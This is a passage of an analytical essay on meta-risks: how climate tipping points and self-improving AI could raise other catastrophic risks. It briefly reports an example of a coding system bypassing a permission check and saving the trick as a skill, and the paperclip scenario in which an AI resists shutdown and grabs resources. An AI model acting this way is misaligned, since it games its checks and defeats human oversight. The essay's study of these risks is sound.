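Two studies from 2025 appear to conflict on whether the Atlantic overturning circulation could shut down. *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (Baker and colleagues) tested 34 climate models under extreme greenhouse gas levels or large amounts of fresh water. The circulation weakened but survived, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse in CMIP6 projections* (Drijfhout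 and colleagues) examined simulations that continue past 2100. The northern part of the circulation shut down in 70 per cent of runs with high emissions, 37 per cent with intermediate emissions and 25 per cent with low emissions.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a collapse. Drijfhout and colleagues also found that a shallow, weak circulation remained. Europe could suffer most of the harm from losing the northern branch even if the rest survived. The percentages in the Drijfhout study are fractions of model runs, not probabilities, because the models share many assumptions and may share errors.

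### How one tipping point can trigger another

Researchers usually study cascades with simplified models rather than full climate simulations, which would take too long to run thousands of times. In a common version, each system has a state *x*, which is about −1 before tipping and +1 after. It changes according to:

d*x*/d*t* = (−*x*³ + *x* + push) / τ

Here τ sets how fast the system responds. While the push is small, the system has two stable states and stays in the one it started in. Once the push exceeds about 0.385, the untipped state disappears and the system moves to the tipped one. Warming provides part of the push, and other systems can provide the rest.

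For example, suppose system B would tip at 2°C on its own. At 1.7°C, warming supplies 85 per cent of the necessary push, or about 0.327 of the 0.385 needed. If system A then tips and adds 0.08, the total reaches 0.407 and B tips too. A's tipping has lowered B's effective threshold from 2°C to about 1.6°C. If A's tipping instead made B more stable, its contribution would be negative and B's threshold would rise.

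*Modelling nonlinear dynamics of interacting tipping elements on complex networks* (2020) describes PyCascades, a software package for simulating interacting tipping elements, and applies it to Greenland, West Antarctica, the AMOC and the Amazon. *Adaptive Dynamical Networks* (2023), a review, summarises a study of these four systems in which the ice sheets tended to start cascades and the AMOC tended to pass them on. This makes physical sense, since meltwater from Greenland dilutes the North Atlantic.

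The order of events does not always show what caused what. *What do we mean, 'tipping cascade'?* (2021) points out that people often use "cascade" and "domino effect" interchangeably, although one event in a cascade does not have to directly cause the next. Two systems may tip one after the other because warming crosses both thresholds, much as hostility made both the collapse of the trade agreement and the war more likely.

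The main weakness of these models is that the strengths of the links come largely from expert judgement. *Emergence of cascading dynamics in interacting tipping elements of ecology and climate* (2019) describes early tipping through such links as "hypothetical, but mathematically possible". *Climate tipping point interactions and cascades* (2024), a review of the field, concludes that researchers cannot rule out cascades over centuries to millennia at 1.5 to 2°C, or sooner above 2°C. Neither paper estimates the probability of such cascades.

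Global Tipping Points assessed 20 interactions and found most of them destabilising. The AMOC was involved in 45 per cent. The count does not measure how strong each interaction is, so it cannot show how close the whole system is to a cascade.

### The "hothouse" trajectory

Ripple and colleagues distinguish a hothouse state from a hothouse trajectory. The state is a far-off period of extreme heat and much higher seas. On the trajectory, feedbacks commit the planet to that state even if people later cut emissions. A generation could therefore enter the trajectory without living to see the worst of the heat. Eos' *Earth's Climate May Go from Greenhouse to Hothouse* describes the hothouse scenario as temperatures staying about 5°C above pre-industrial levels in the long term.

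According to Ripple and colleagues, current commitments would lead to peak warming of roughly 2.8°C by 2100. They count 16 major tipping elements, ten of which could add to global warming. They also cite model results in which temporarily overshooting the temperature target raises tipping risks by up to 72 per cent. This is a relative increase, so a 10 per cent risk would become at most about 17 per cent.

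Their main example starts in the Arctic. Melting ice there adds fresh water to the Atlantic and weakens the AMOC. Tropical rain then shifts, part of the Amazon dries out and dies, and the carbon it releases causes more warming. The last steps are the least certain. Global Tipping Points lists the AMOC's effect on the Amazon among the few interactions that may be stabilising, at least in the southern forest, while Ripple and colleagues expect drought in the north. The PyCascades paper also treats this link as uncertain.

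Tipping points alone would also be unlikely to supply enough heat quickly for this scenario. Getting from 2.8°C to 5°C would take another 2.2°C, and dieback of the Amazon might add 0.1 to 0.2°C. Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimate that an AMOC collapse would cool the planet by about 0.5°C on average, though it would do great damage in particular regions. Much of the extra warming would probably have to come from high sensitivity to carbon dioxide or continued emissions.

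Ripple and colleagues acknowledge that there is no precise scientific answer to whether the world is now at risk of entering a hothouse trajectory, and they regard this uncertainty as a reason for immediate precaution. That may be right as policy, but an assessor still can't assign a firm value to P(M), the probability of the meta-risk. It is more useful to estimate how particular levels of warming would affect other risks. Global Tipping Points takes a similar approach by sorting dangers by temperature instead of likelihood.

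### Simultaneous harvest failures

World trade normally protects countries from a bad harvest, because a drought in one exporting region rarely coincides with droughts in all the others. *Future warming increases probability of globally synchronized maize production shocks* (Tigchelaar and colleagues, 2018) estimates how warming would change this. It combines the past relationship between temperature and maize yields with climate projections, and examines the four largest exporters, which supply 87 per cent of internationally traded maize.

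At the time of the study, the chance that all four would lose more than 10 per cent of production in the same year was close to zero. It rises to 7 per cent a year at 2°C of warming and 86 per cent at 4°C. The estimate assumes that farmers don't adapt, for instance by planting heat-tolerant varieties, so the 4°C figure probably overstates the danger. The estimate covers only one crop, but it also leaves out abrupt changes such as an AMOC collapse, which could hit several crops at once.

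A 10 per cent loss of maize would not by itself cause a global famine, since much of the crop feeds animals and countries hold reserves. Its effect on other risks may be more important. If a large volcanic eruption dimmed the sun in the year after a shared harvest failure, governments would have smaller reserves, prices would be higher, and some exporters would already have banned sales abroad.

### Armed conflict

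*Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict* (Hsiang, Burke and Miguel, 2013) pooled 60 earlier studies. Most of these compared a place with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between places, such as terrain or colonial history. Violence between individuals rose by about 4 per cent, and conflict between groups by about 14 per cent, with a shift of one standard deviation towards warmer temperatures or more extreme rainfall.

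These are relative changes, so if a country has a 5 per cent chance of civil war in a normal year, a 14 per cent increase takes it to 5.7 per cent, not 19 per cent. Year-to-year weather is also an imperfect guide to a century of warming. Farmers can adapt better to gradual change than to a sudden drought, but several hot decades might exhaust savings that would have covered one bad year.

Other researchers argued that such studies concentrate on places already prone to violence. To find out where the field agreed, Mach and colleagues (2019), in *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, interviewed 11 experts with differing views and had them debate their estimates. The experts agreed that climate has influenced armed conflict within countries, and judged that it had affected 3 to 20 per cent of the risk over the past century. They considered poverty and weak government much more important.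 They gave a 13 per cent chance that climate would substantially increase conflict risk at about 2°C of warming, and 26 per cent at about 4°C.

Neither study is evidence about world war, because their data come mainly from assaults, riots and civil wars. These differ from a war between nuclear-armed states in who decides to fight and what deters them. Multiplying the 35 per cent chance of a great-power war by 1.14 for each standard deviation of warming would therefore give a precise but unsupported answer. Warming could still make such a war more likely, for example through disputes over shared rivers, but the case for that rests on reasoning about mechanisms.

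### Displacement and disease

The World Bank's *Groundswell Part 2* (Clement et al., 2021) models how people would move as water supplies, crop yields and sea levels change. In its worst scenario, 216 million people in six regions move within their own countries by 2050. Early action on emissions and development cuts the number by up to 80 per cent.

The model counts only moves within countries, although headlines often present these people as refugees crossing borders. The distinction matters for other risks because migration to a nearby city may strain housing and water, but there is much less evidence that it would lead to war between states. Such a move can also protect a family from the next drought.

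Animals will move too. *Climate change increases cross-species viral transmission risk* (Carlson et al., 2022) projected where 3,139 mammal species would live in 2070 and which would meet for the first time. It estimated that these meetings would lead to viruses jumping between species about 4,000 times, often in densely populated parts of Africa and Asia. In these projections, keeping warming below 2°C did not reduce the number.

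The 4,000 jumps are between wild mammals, and very few would lead to a human outbreak. An assessor cannot calculate the probability of a pandemic by dividing this number by the number of past jumps, because the probability also depends on contact with people, how well a virus spreads between people and how quickly doctors notice it. The study is evidence for an increase in the risk of natural pandemics but does not estimate its size. It provides no evidence about engineered pandemics, which make up most of the pandemic risk in Ord's estimates.

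### Less capacity for everything else

Pakistan's 2022 floods show how heavily climate damage can draw on a government's reserves. They affected about 33 million people and caused around $30 billion of damage and economic losses, according to the government's *Post-Disaster Needs Assessment*. The country was already in financial trouble. As the floods spread, the International Monetary Fund released a loan payment of $1.1 billion, less than 4% of the cost.

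The floods also raised the risk of malaria. Mosquitoes bred in the standing water, and damaged clinics struggled to treat patients. The World Health Organization's *World malaria report 2023* estimated that cases rose from 500,000 in 2021 to 2.6 million in 2022. Climate change was not the only cause, since monsoon floods are common and poor housing and drainage made these worse. But the case shows how one disaster can create a new hazard and weaken the defence against it.

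No comparable study measures the loss of capacity worldwide. The University of Exeter expects tipping points to cause "profound risks" in nine areas, including food security, energy infrastructure and social cohesion, but says its analysis relies heavily on inferences from research on ordinary climate damage. Loss of capacity may be the most important channel for a meta-risk, because money and competent officials help against every hazard, but it is also the channel with the least evidence about its size.

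### How much existential risk climate change adds

Beard and colleagues (2021) argue in *Assessing climate change's contribution to global catastrophic risk* that researchers should look beyond heat and flooding to the way ecological and social failures reinforce each other, which they call a "global system death spiral". They offer a framework for studying such failures but do not estimate how likely they are.

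Kemp and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, argue more broadly that catastrophic warming is dangerously underexplored. They propose research on four main threats (famine, extreme weather, conflict and disease) and on how these could combine. One of their examples is extreme heat. About 30 million people live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, and that could reach 2 billion by 2070 with high emissions and rapid population growth. Chi Xu, a co-author, noted that the affected areas would include two nuclear powers and seven laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens.

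That overlap is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that heat would cause a nuclear war or a laboratory leak, and Kemp and colleagues do not claim that it would. Their argument is about research priorities. If nobody studies the worst outcomes, we can infer little from the lack of evidence about whether they could happen.

Others think the risk to humanity's survival is small. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change over the next century at about 1 in 1,000, a hundredth of his figure for AI. In *Climate Change and Longtermism*, Halstead (2022) built several models of how warming could directly cause human extinction and struggled to get the probability above 1 in 100,000. Even very severe warming would leave large regions where people could live and grow food, so it is hard to see how heat alone would kill everyone.

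In *The Precipice Revisited*, about four years after the book, Ord argued that the risk was lower than he had thought. Emissions were heading between the two lowest of the four paths that scientists originally used, far from the worst, RCP 8.5. The IPCC had also narrowed its estimate of climate sensitivity, and now thought it 95 per cent likely that doubling carbon dioxide would cause less than 5°C of warming. Both changes make extreme heat, the source of most of the existential risk, less likely. Ord noted that policy had helped to reduce emissions, while the new sensitivity range only showed that the danger had been smaller all along. He did not offer a new figure for the risk.

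Ord's revision deals with the steps from emissions to warming, but it does not settle how a given amount of warming affects other risks. Climate change's total contribution to existential risk is very sensitive to that effect. If climate change raised the rest of Ord's one-in-six existential risk by 1 per cent of its value, it would add about 0.17 percentage points, or 1 in 600, which is more than his original figure for climate change itself. But AI accounts for most of the one in six, and it is not obvious that warming makes AI even 1 per cent more dangerous. If warming left the AI risk unchanged and raised the others by 1 per cent, it would add less than 1 in 1,000.

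### The worst path and the expected path

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) replied to *Climate Endgame* in a letter titled *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understudied nor overstated*. They agreed that catastrophes deserve study but objected that climate research already relies too heavily on implausibly high emissions paths. Many alarming projections do come from such paths, and the choice of path greatly affects long-run warming. Ripple and colleagues report a median of 9.6°C of warming by 2300 on the highest path and 3.3°C on a middle one.

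The maize study's figures show how much a forecast depends on the assumed warming path. Suppose, for simplicity, that the world has a 5 per cent chance of reaching 4°C and otherwise warms by 2°C. The annual chance of a shared harvest failure is then (0.05 × 86 per cent) + (0.95 × 7 per cent), or about 11 per cent. An assessor who treated 4°C as the expected outcome would report 86 per cent, nearly eight times as much.

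Dropping the worst path altogether would also be wrong, because in this example the unlikely 4°C world contributes 4.3 of the 11 percentage points. Avoiding the highest emissions doesn't guarantee avoiding 4°C either. If the forecast of 2.8°C assumes that doubling carbon dioxide causes 3°C of warming, and the true figure is 5°C, crude scaling gives 4.7°C, though the oceans would delay part of that warming until after 2100. The IPCC's revised range still leaves about a 1 in 20 chance that doubling carbon dioxide causes 5°C of warming or more.

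## Tracing what self-improving AI would do to other risks

Self-improving AI would alter other risks mainly by speeding up invention, whereas climate change alters them by changing physical conditions such as temperature and rainfall. If AI research sped up sharply, hackers, vaccine designers and armies would get new tools sooner, and governments would have less time to prepare. An assessor therefore has to estimate whether AI progress can accelerate by itself, then what faster progress would do to each other risk.

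### From Good's argument to automated AI research

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outperformed people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

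Good did not show how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the intelligence explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find. Machines could then keep improving themselves while progress slowed.

In the modern version of the argument, AI takes over the work of the people who build it:

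1. A developer trains an AI system that can do some AI research, such as writing code and running experiments.
2. The developer runs many copies of the system at once.
3. The copies find better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same computing power.
4. The developer uses these algorithms to train a successor.
5. The successor does research better or faster, and the cycle repeats.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a system that corrects a single piece of work, one that keeps what it learned for later tasks, and one that changes how it improves. Many current systems keep what they learn but don't necessarily change how they improve.

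The cycle can pass on faults as well as abilities. In an example from Gong and colleagues, a coding system bypasses a permission check, gets a high score for finishing the task and saves the trick as a reusable skill. A model trained on that system's work may then learn the trick, and deleting the original skill would not remove it from the new model. Existing studies show parts of this process, but they do not necessarily show danger building up over many generations. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI.

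### When progress feeds on itself

The parameter *r* measures the strength of the feedback. It is the number of times software capability doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. Software capability means how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if *r* is below 1.

Suppose AI does all the research, the stock of chips is fixed and the first doubling of total research takes 12 months. If *r* is 1.2, software capability rises by a factor of 2^1.2, or 2.3. The next doubling requires twice as much new research, but the AI now works 2.3 times as fast, so the doubling takes 12 × 2 / 2.3, or 10.4 months. If *r* is 0.7, software capability rises by a factor of only 1.6, and the next doubling takes 14.8 months.

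| Round | New research needed | Time if *r* = 1.2 | Capability if *r* = 1.2 | Time if *r* = 0.7 | Capability if *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 unit | 12 months | 2.3 times the start | 12 months | 1.6 times the start |
| 2 | 2 units | 10.4 months | 5.3 times | 14.8 months | 2.6 times |
| 3 | 4 units | 9.1 months | 12.1 times | 18.2 months | 4.3 times |

Each round takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. With *r* at 1.2, the rounds shrink fast enough that infinitely many would fit into about 7.7 years. No real system can improve without limit, so *r* would have to fall at some point, but a few years of acceleration could still transform other risks. With *r* at 0.7, each round takes longer than the last, but AI still becomes four times as capable in under four years.

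Cunningham and colleagues estimate a closely related quantity, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a ratio of 1, on the boundary. But the estimates they cite of efficiency growth for the most advanced models range from 2.5-fold a year, counting only the initial stage of training, to tenfold for the whole process. If research effort still tripled each year, the ratio would be between 0.8 and 2.1. We therefore cannot tell from the historical record which column of the table is closer to the truth.

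### Limits on computing power and experiments

The table assumes that research consists entirely of thinking, which AI can supply in any quantity. But AI research also requires experiments, which need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 to train the final versions of its models, and the other 90 per cent for experiments.

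Suppose thinking and experiments matter equally and the stock of chips for experiments is fixed. Doubling the thinking then raises research output by only 41 per cent (the square root of 2 is about 1.41). With *r* at 1.2, the three rounds now take 12, 15.8 and 20.9 months, so progress slows down. Progress would accelerate only if *r* were above 2.

More chips would relax this limit. In the same example, the stock would have to grow by about 74 per cent during each round to keep every round at 12 months. The world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, so the limit would matter only if that growth slowed. Growth might slow because power and money are finite and local opposition can block construction. In the first three months of 2026, such opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States. But better algorithms could let each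 experiment use less computing power, and revenue from more capable AI could pay for more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, show that such economic feedback can help offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Some algorithms may also improve capability only in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and computing power. With 100 units of computing power, raising algorithmic quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer has more computing power.

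Progress could also come in a spurt that soon ends. If two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them free, the total cost only halves. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI research agents to robots that help pick apples. The robots quickly clear the low branches, but their fast start does not show that they can reach the higher ones.

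Researchers have not settled how much these limits matter. A study of whether computing power and researchers can substitute for each other was inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, note that experts "disreagree wildly" about how much a million AIs, each better than the best human researcher, would speed up progress. One possible experiment is to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their results. This would be expensive, but researchers could run a cheaper version by asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as many chips, or both.

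### Where things stood in autumn 2026

The best available calculation, by Cunningham and colleagues, suggests that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests into one number. They calculate that progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

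Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers estimated in a 2026 survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. If the effect was negligible in February 2025, a fourfold gain over 16 points comes to 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

The fourfold figure is self-reported and probably too high. In an early-2025 trial by Becker and colleagues at METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 estimated that AI had multiplied their productivity by 1.4 to 2. If productivity only doubled over 16 points, the gain would be about 4 per cent per point.

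But an average since early 2025 may also understate how strong the feedback is now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Two of the economists behind the calculation call it "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on AI doing AI research, all of them self-reported. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Anthropic says Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before it previewed its coding tool. Anthropic also reported that an early version of its Mythos model made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. In a September 2026 post on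 measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and it found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

These figures are compatible because AI can do much more of the work without speeding it up by the same amount. If AI writes most of the code but people still choose the experiments and wait for the results, progress may barely accelerate. In *Where's the "Intelligence Explosion"?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam takes a sceptical view, reading OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

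Whether AI progress appears to be accelerating also depends on the index used. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that outside estimates put Mythos on the existing trend of Epoch's index, but on Anthropic's version it represented about six months of progress in two. His best guess is that Anthropic's version includes more coding and autonomous work. If so, AI may be accelerating more in the skills that AI research requires than in others.

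Many people in the industry expect AI research to become much more automated soon. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that there is at least a 60 per cent chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. In September 2026, he and more than 20 other researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a paper on the pace of AI that tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028, according to the magazine *Exame*. Investors are betting on similar dates. Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

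Clark and Pachocki know their companies' unpublished results, but they work for firms that benefit when investors expect rapid progress. Their forecasts are also about whether AI research will be automated, not whether progress will accelerate. AI could be doing all AI research by 2028, and progress would still slow each year if *r* turned out to be 0.7.

### What AI researchers fear

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine worked or studied at universities, three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

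Twenty of the 25 participants ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. In 18 transcripts, Field and colleagues found a "meta risk concern", their term for a participant expecting automated research to amplify other AI risks. One participant said, "It just speeds up other threat models." In 17 transcripts, participants feared that AI would develop faster than institutions could understand or control it. Six raised the concentration of power, and six the loss of jobs or human relevance.

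Most participants described a similar path, in which AI becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research. They disagreed about what would happen next. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself, but 16 transcripts contain doubts about explosive growth. Participants mentioned limits on computing power in 11 interviews and limits on data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI.

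Researchers at the leading companies were more likely than academics to see a clear path to automation. They have seen recent progress up close, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies. Academics may be too cautious for professional reasons, since one student said raising these ideas at a university could get someone "derided" as a crackpot.

The public might not see an acceleration when it starts. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep research-capable AI for internal use, and only a fifth expected them to release it. Keeping it private would deny competitors a useful tool and save scarce chips for research, although companies also need revenue from customers.

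Participants were divided over red lines, which are limits that, if crossed, should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. Some doubted that anyone could verify compliance, and others feared that an early limit would block beneficial work while a late one would be useless. The most serious objection was that a precise limit, though easier to enforce than a vague one, may no longer cover the danger. A vague limit, such as "no autonomous self-improvement", is hard to enforce because programmers have used software to improve software for decades.

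For example, suppose regulators in 2025 had set the limit at AI outperforming a researcher given 40 hours to solve a problem. By April 2026, Mythos had reportedly beaten people under roughly those conditions on some optimisation problems. It would arguably have crossed the limit even though, on the estimates above, progress was not yet sustaining itself. A developer could also stay under the limit by splitting long projects into short tasks, while the real danger grew. Five participants clearly preferred transparency measures, such as mandatory reporting, to fixed limits.

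The study is better evidence of which arguments researchers make than of how many researchers accept them. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 who agreed may have been unusually concerned about the subject. Ten of them came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. Field alone developed the categories and applied them to the transcripts, and the team used Claude to classify answers for its charts. The interview script also included a direct question about whether automated research would amplify other risks, which probably increased the number of participants who said it would.

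### Biological weapons and medicine

Biological weapons are the channel with the most useful estimates. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts on the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent at the time, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The test for a meta-risk requires this comparison, which gives a difference of 1.2 percentage points a year. The experts thought that safeguards on AI models and mandatory checks on orders for synthetic DNA could bring the risk down to 0.4 per cent.

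On these figures, the added risk also depends on how long AI is dangerous before defences are ready. If AI would reach the dangerous level in year six without self-improvement, and defences will be ready in year eight, the world is exposed for two years, which adds about 2.4 percentage points of risk. If self-improvement brings the dangerous level forward to year two and the defences still take eight years, the exposure lasts six years and adds 7.2 points. But if AI also brings the defences forward by four years, to year four, the exposure again lasts two years and self-improvement adds no further risk.

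The experts' estimates may be too high, because solving problems on paper is easier than doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed the core laboratory tasks, compared with 7 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025 but is weak evidence about later ones.

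AI can also reduce the harm from disease. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to find a biological target for a lung disease and design a drug that acts on that target. In a 2025 trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in those on a placebo. But the drug still needs larger and longer trials, and AI cannot make patients' lungs respond faster. Attackers do not need regulatory approval, so faster research could help them before it helps doctors.

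### Cyberattacks

A feedback loop would probably affect software first. Cunningham and colleagues think that acceleration is more likely in narrow skills that AI can practise and check automatically, such as coding and mathematics, than in broad ones. Hacking is well suited to this kind of practice, because an attack on a test system either works or fails within seconds.

*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), warns that AI could also let one motivated person do what previously required a team of experts and large resources. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a few attacks succeeded, and Anthropic released little evidence that outsiders could check. Axios notes that by August 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic had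 also reached real systems during testing.

Defenders can use the same skills. In the 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, an American military research agency, automated systems found 77 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted in software and repaired 61 per cent. But a defender has to repair all the important flaws and persuade users to install the repairs, while an attacker needs only one flaw. Hospitals and power companies often run old software that is hard to update, so they could remain vulnerable long after AI finds a fix.

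A large cyberattack would change other risks too. For example, if it caused a long power cut during an epidemic, it would disable hospitals, spoil vaccines and make it harder to count cases. An assessor who measured cyber risk only in stolen money would miss these effects.

### Nuclear stability and public knowledge

Nuclear deterrence depends on each country's confidence that some of its weapons would survive a first strike. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) warns that AI could undermine this confidence by helping an enemy track mobile missile launchers. Even if the technology doesn't work, a government that wrongly believes its weapons are exposed may be tempted to use them early. But better surveillance could also reassure both sides that no attack is coming.

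Self-improvement would add a reason for conflict. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a small lead in technical skill could become a large gap in power. A country that expected to fall permanently behind might sabotage its rival's data centres, or threaten war, while it still could. This incentive depends on what leaders believe about *r*, so it could raise the risk of war even if the true value is below 1.

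Some evidence suggests that AI gives dangerous advice in a crisis. Kenneth Payne (2026), of King's College London, had leading models play opposing nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of them. No real lives were at stake, and human leaders have avoided using nuclear weapons in every crisis since 1945. The result is therefore a reason to keep AI away from launch decisions, but we can't use it to estimate how likely a war is.

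AI can make people's beliefs either less or more accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. But *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that a conversation with AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent for at least two months. Whether AI makes beliefs more or less accurate depends greatly on who gives it instructions. If false claims spread faster than corrections, people will be slower to accept warnings about every other hazard.

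### Forecasting, electricity and emissions

AI already improves some weather warnings. Google DeepMind's GenCast, a weather model published in 2024, outperformed the leading European forecasting system on 97 per cent of 1,320 measures and produced a 15-day forecast in eight minutes. Earlier storm warnings can save lives without changing the climate, if people receive them and have somewhere safe to go.

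The effect on emissions is easier to calculate. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5 per cent of the world's total, and would use 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. It expected their emissions to rise from 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to about 300 million by 2035, or 500 million if AI grows especially fast. It estimated that wide use of existing AI tools, for example to run factories and buildings more efficiently, could cut emissions by about 1,400 million tonnes a year by 2035.

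On these figures, AI would save 1,400 million tonnes of emissions a year and produce 300 million, a net reduction of 1,100 million. It would break even if 21 per cent of the potential savings were achieved, or 36 per cent in the fast-growth case. The estimate of AI's own emissions is too high because it counts every data centre, and many of them do other work. But the savings are much less certain than the electricity use. The agency found no momentum towards such wide adoption, and people may respond to cheaper energy by using more of it.

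Even the full net saving would have little effect on warming. The IPCC estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted causes about 0.45°C of warming. Saving 1.1 billion tonnes every year for 25 years would therefore prevent only about 0.01°C. Existing AI tools won't raise or lower the risk of crossing a climate tipping point by much.

These estimates leave out self-improving AI, which could have a much larger effect. If it made clean energy far cheaper, emissions could fall many times more than estimated. If it led companies to build ten times as many data centres as expected in 2030, those data centres would use about 9,450 terawatt-hours a year. With today's average mix of power stations, that would emit roughly 4.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, three times the estimated reduction. AI may also design a better solar panel long before the factories to make it and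 the power lines to connect it can be built.

### Sudden takeover or accumulating damage

An AI catastrophe might combine the separate channels described so far. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts the gradual accumulation of damage with what she calls the decisive hypothesis, in which an AI far more capable than people abruptly causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline.

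The standard argument that an AI might suddenly take over is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips acquires computers and factories, and it stops people from switching it off because being switched off would mean fewer paperclips. The resources it acquires help it to acquire more. Self-improvement makes this scenario more plausible, because the AI might become uncontrollable before anyone noticed.

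To illustrate gradual accumulation, Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, personalised propaganda has destroyed public trust, and criminals can easily get into networks through household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets collapse, people don't believe official instructions, and governments are too busy with crises at home to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

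A single system that can reach almost everything causes the harm in the takeover scenario, whereas in the 2040 scenario many ordinary systems each damage part of society and the harm comes from how the damage combines. Suppose a severe shock has a 1 per cent chance of causing collapse in a healthy society, and each of five problems multiplies that chance by 1.5. Any one problem alone adds half a percentage point, but all five together raise the chance to 7.6 per cent. Studying the problems separately and adding up the results would therefore miss more than half of the increase.

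One objection to the 2040 scenario is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, so a local failure can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. This explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent. The world economy recovered substantially from COVID-19, and the same connections let countries share vaccines. The scenario is therefore more convincing as an account of a global catastrophe than of an existential one.

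Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms well enough to predict a collapse. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is a reason to monitor the harms and look for early warning signs. That is sensible, but her example describes how the harms could interact without estimating how strongly. The multiplier of 1.5 used above is invented. With a multiplier of 1.1, the five problems would raise the chance of collapse to only 1.6 per cent.

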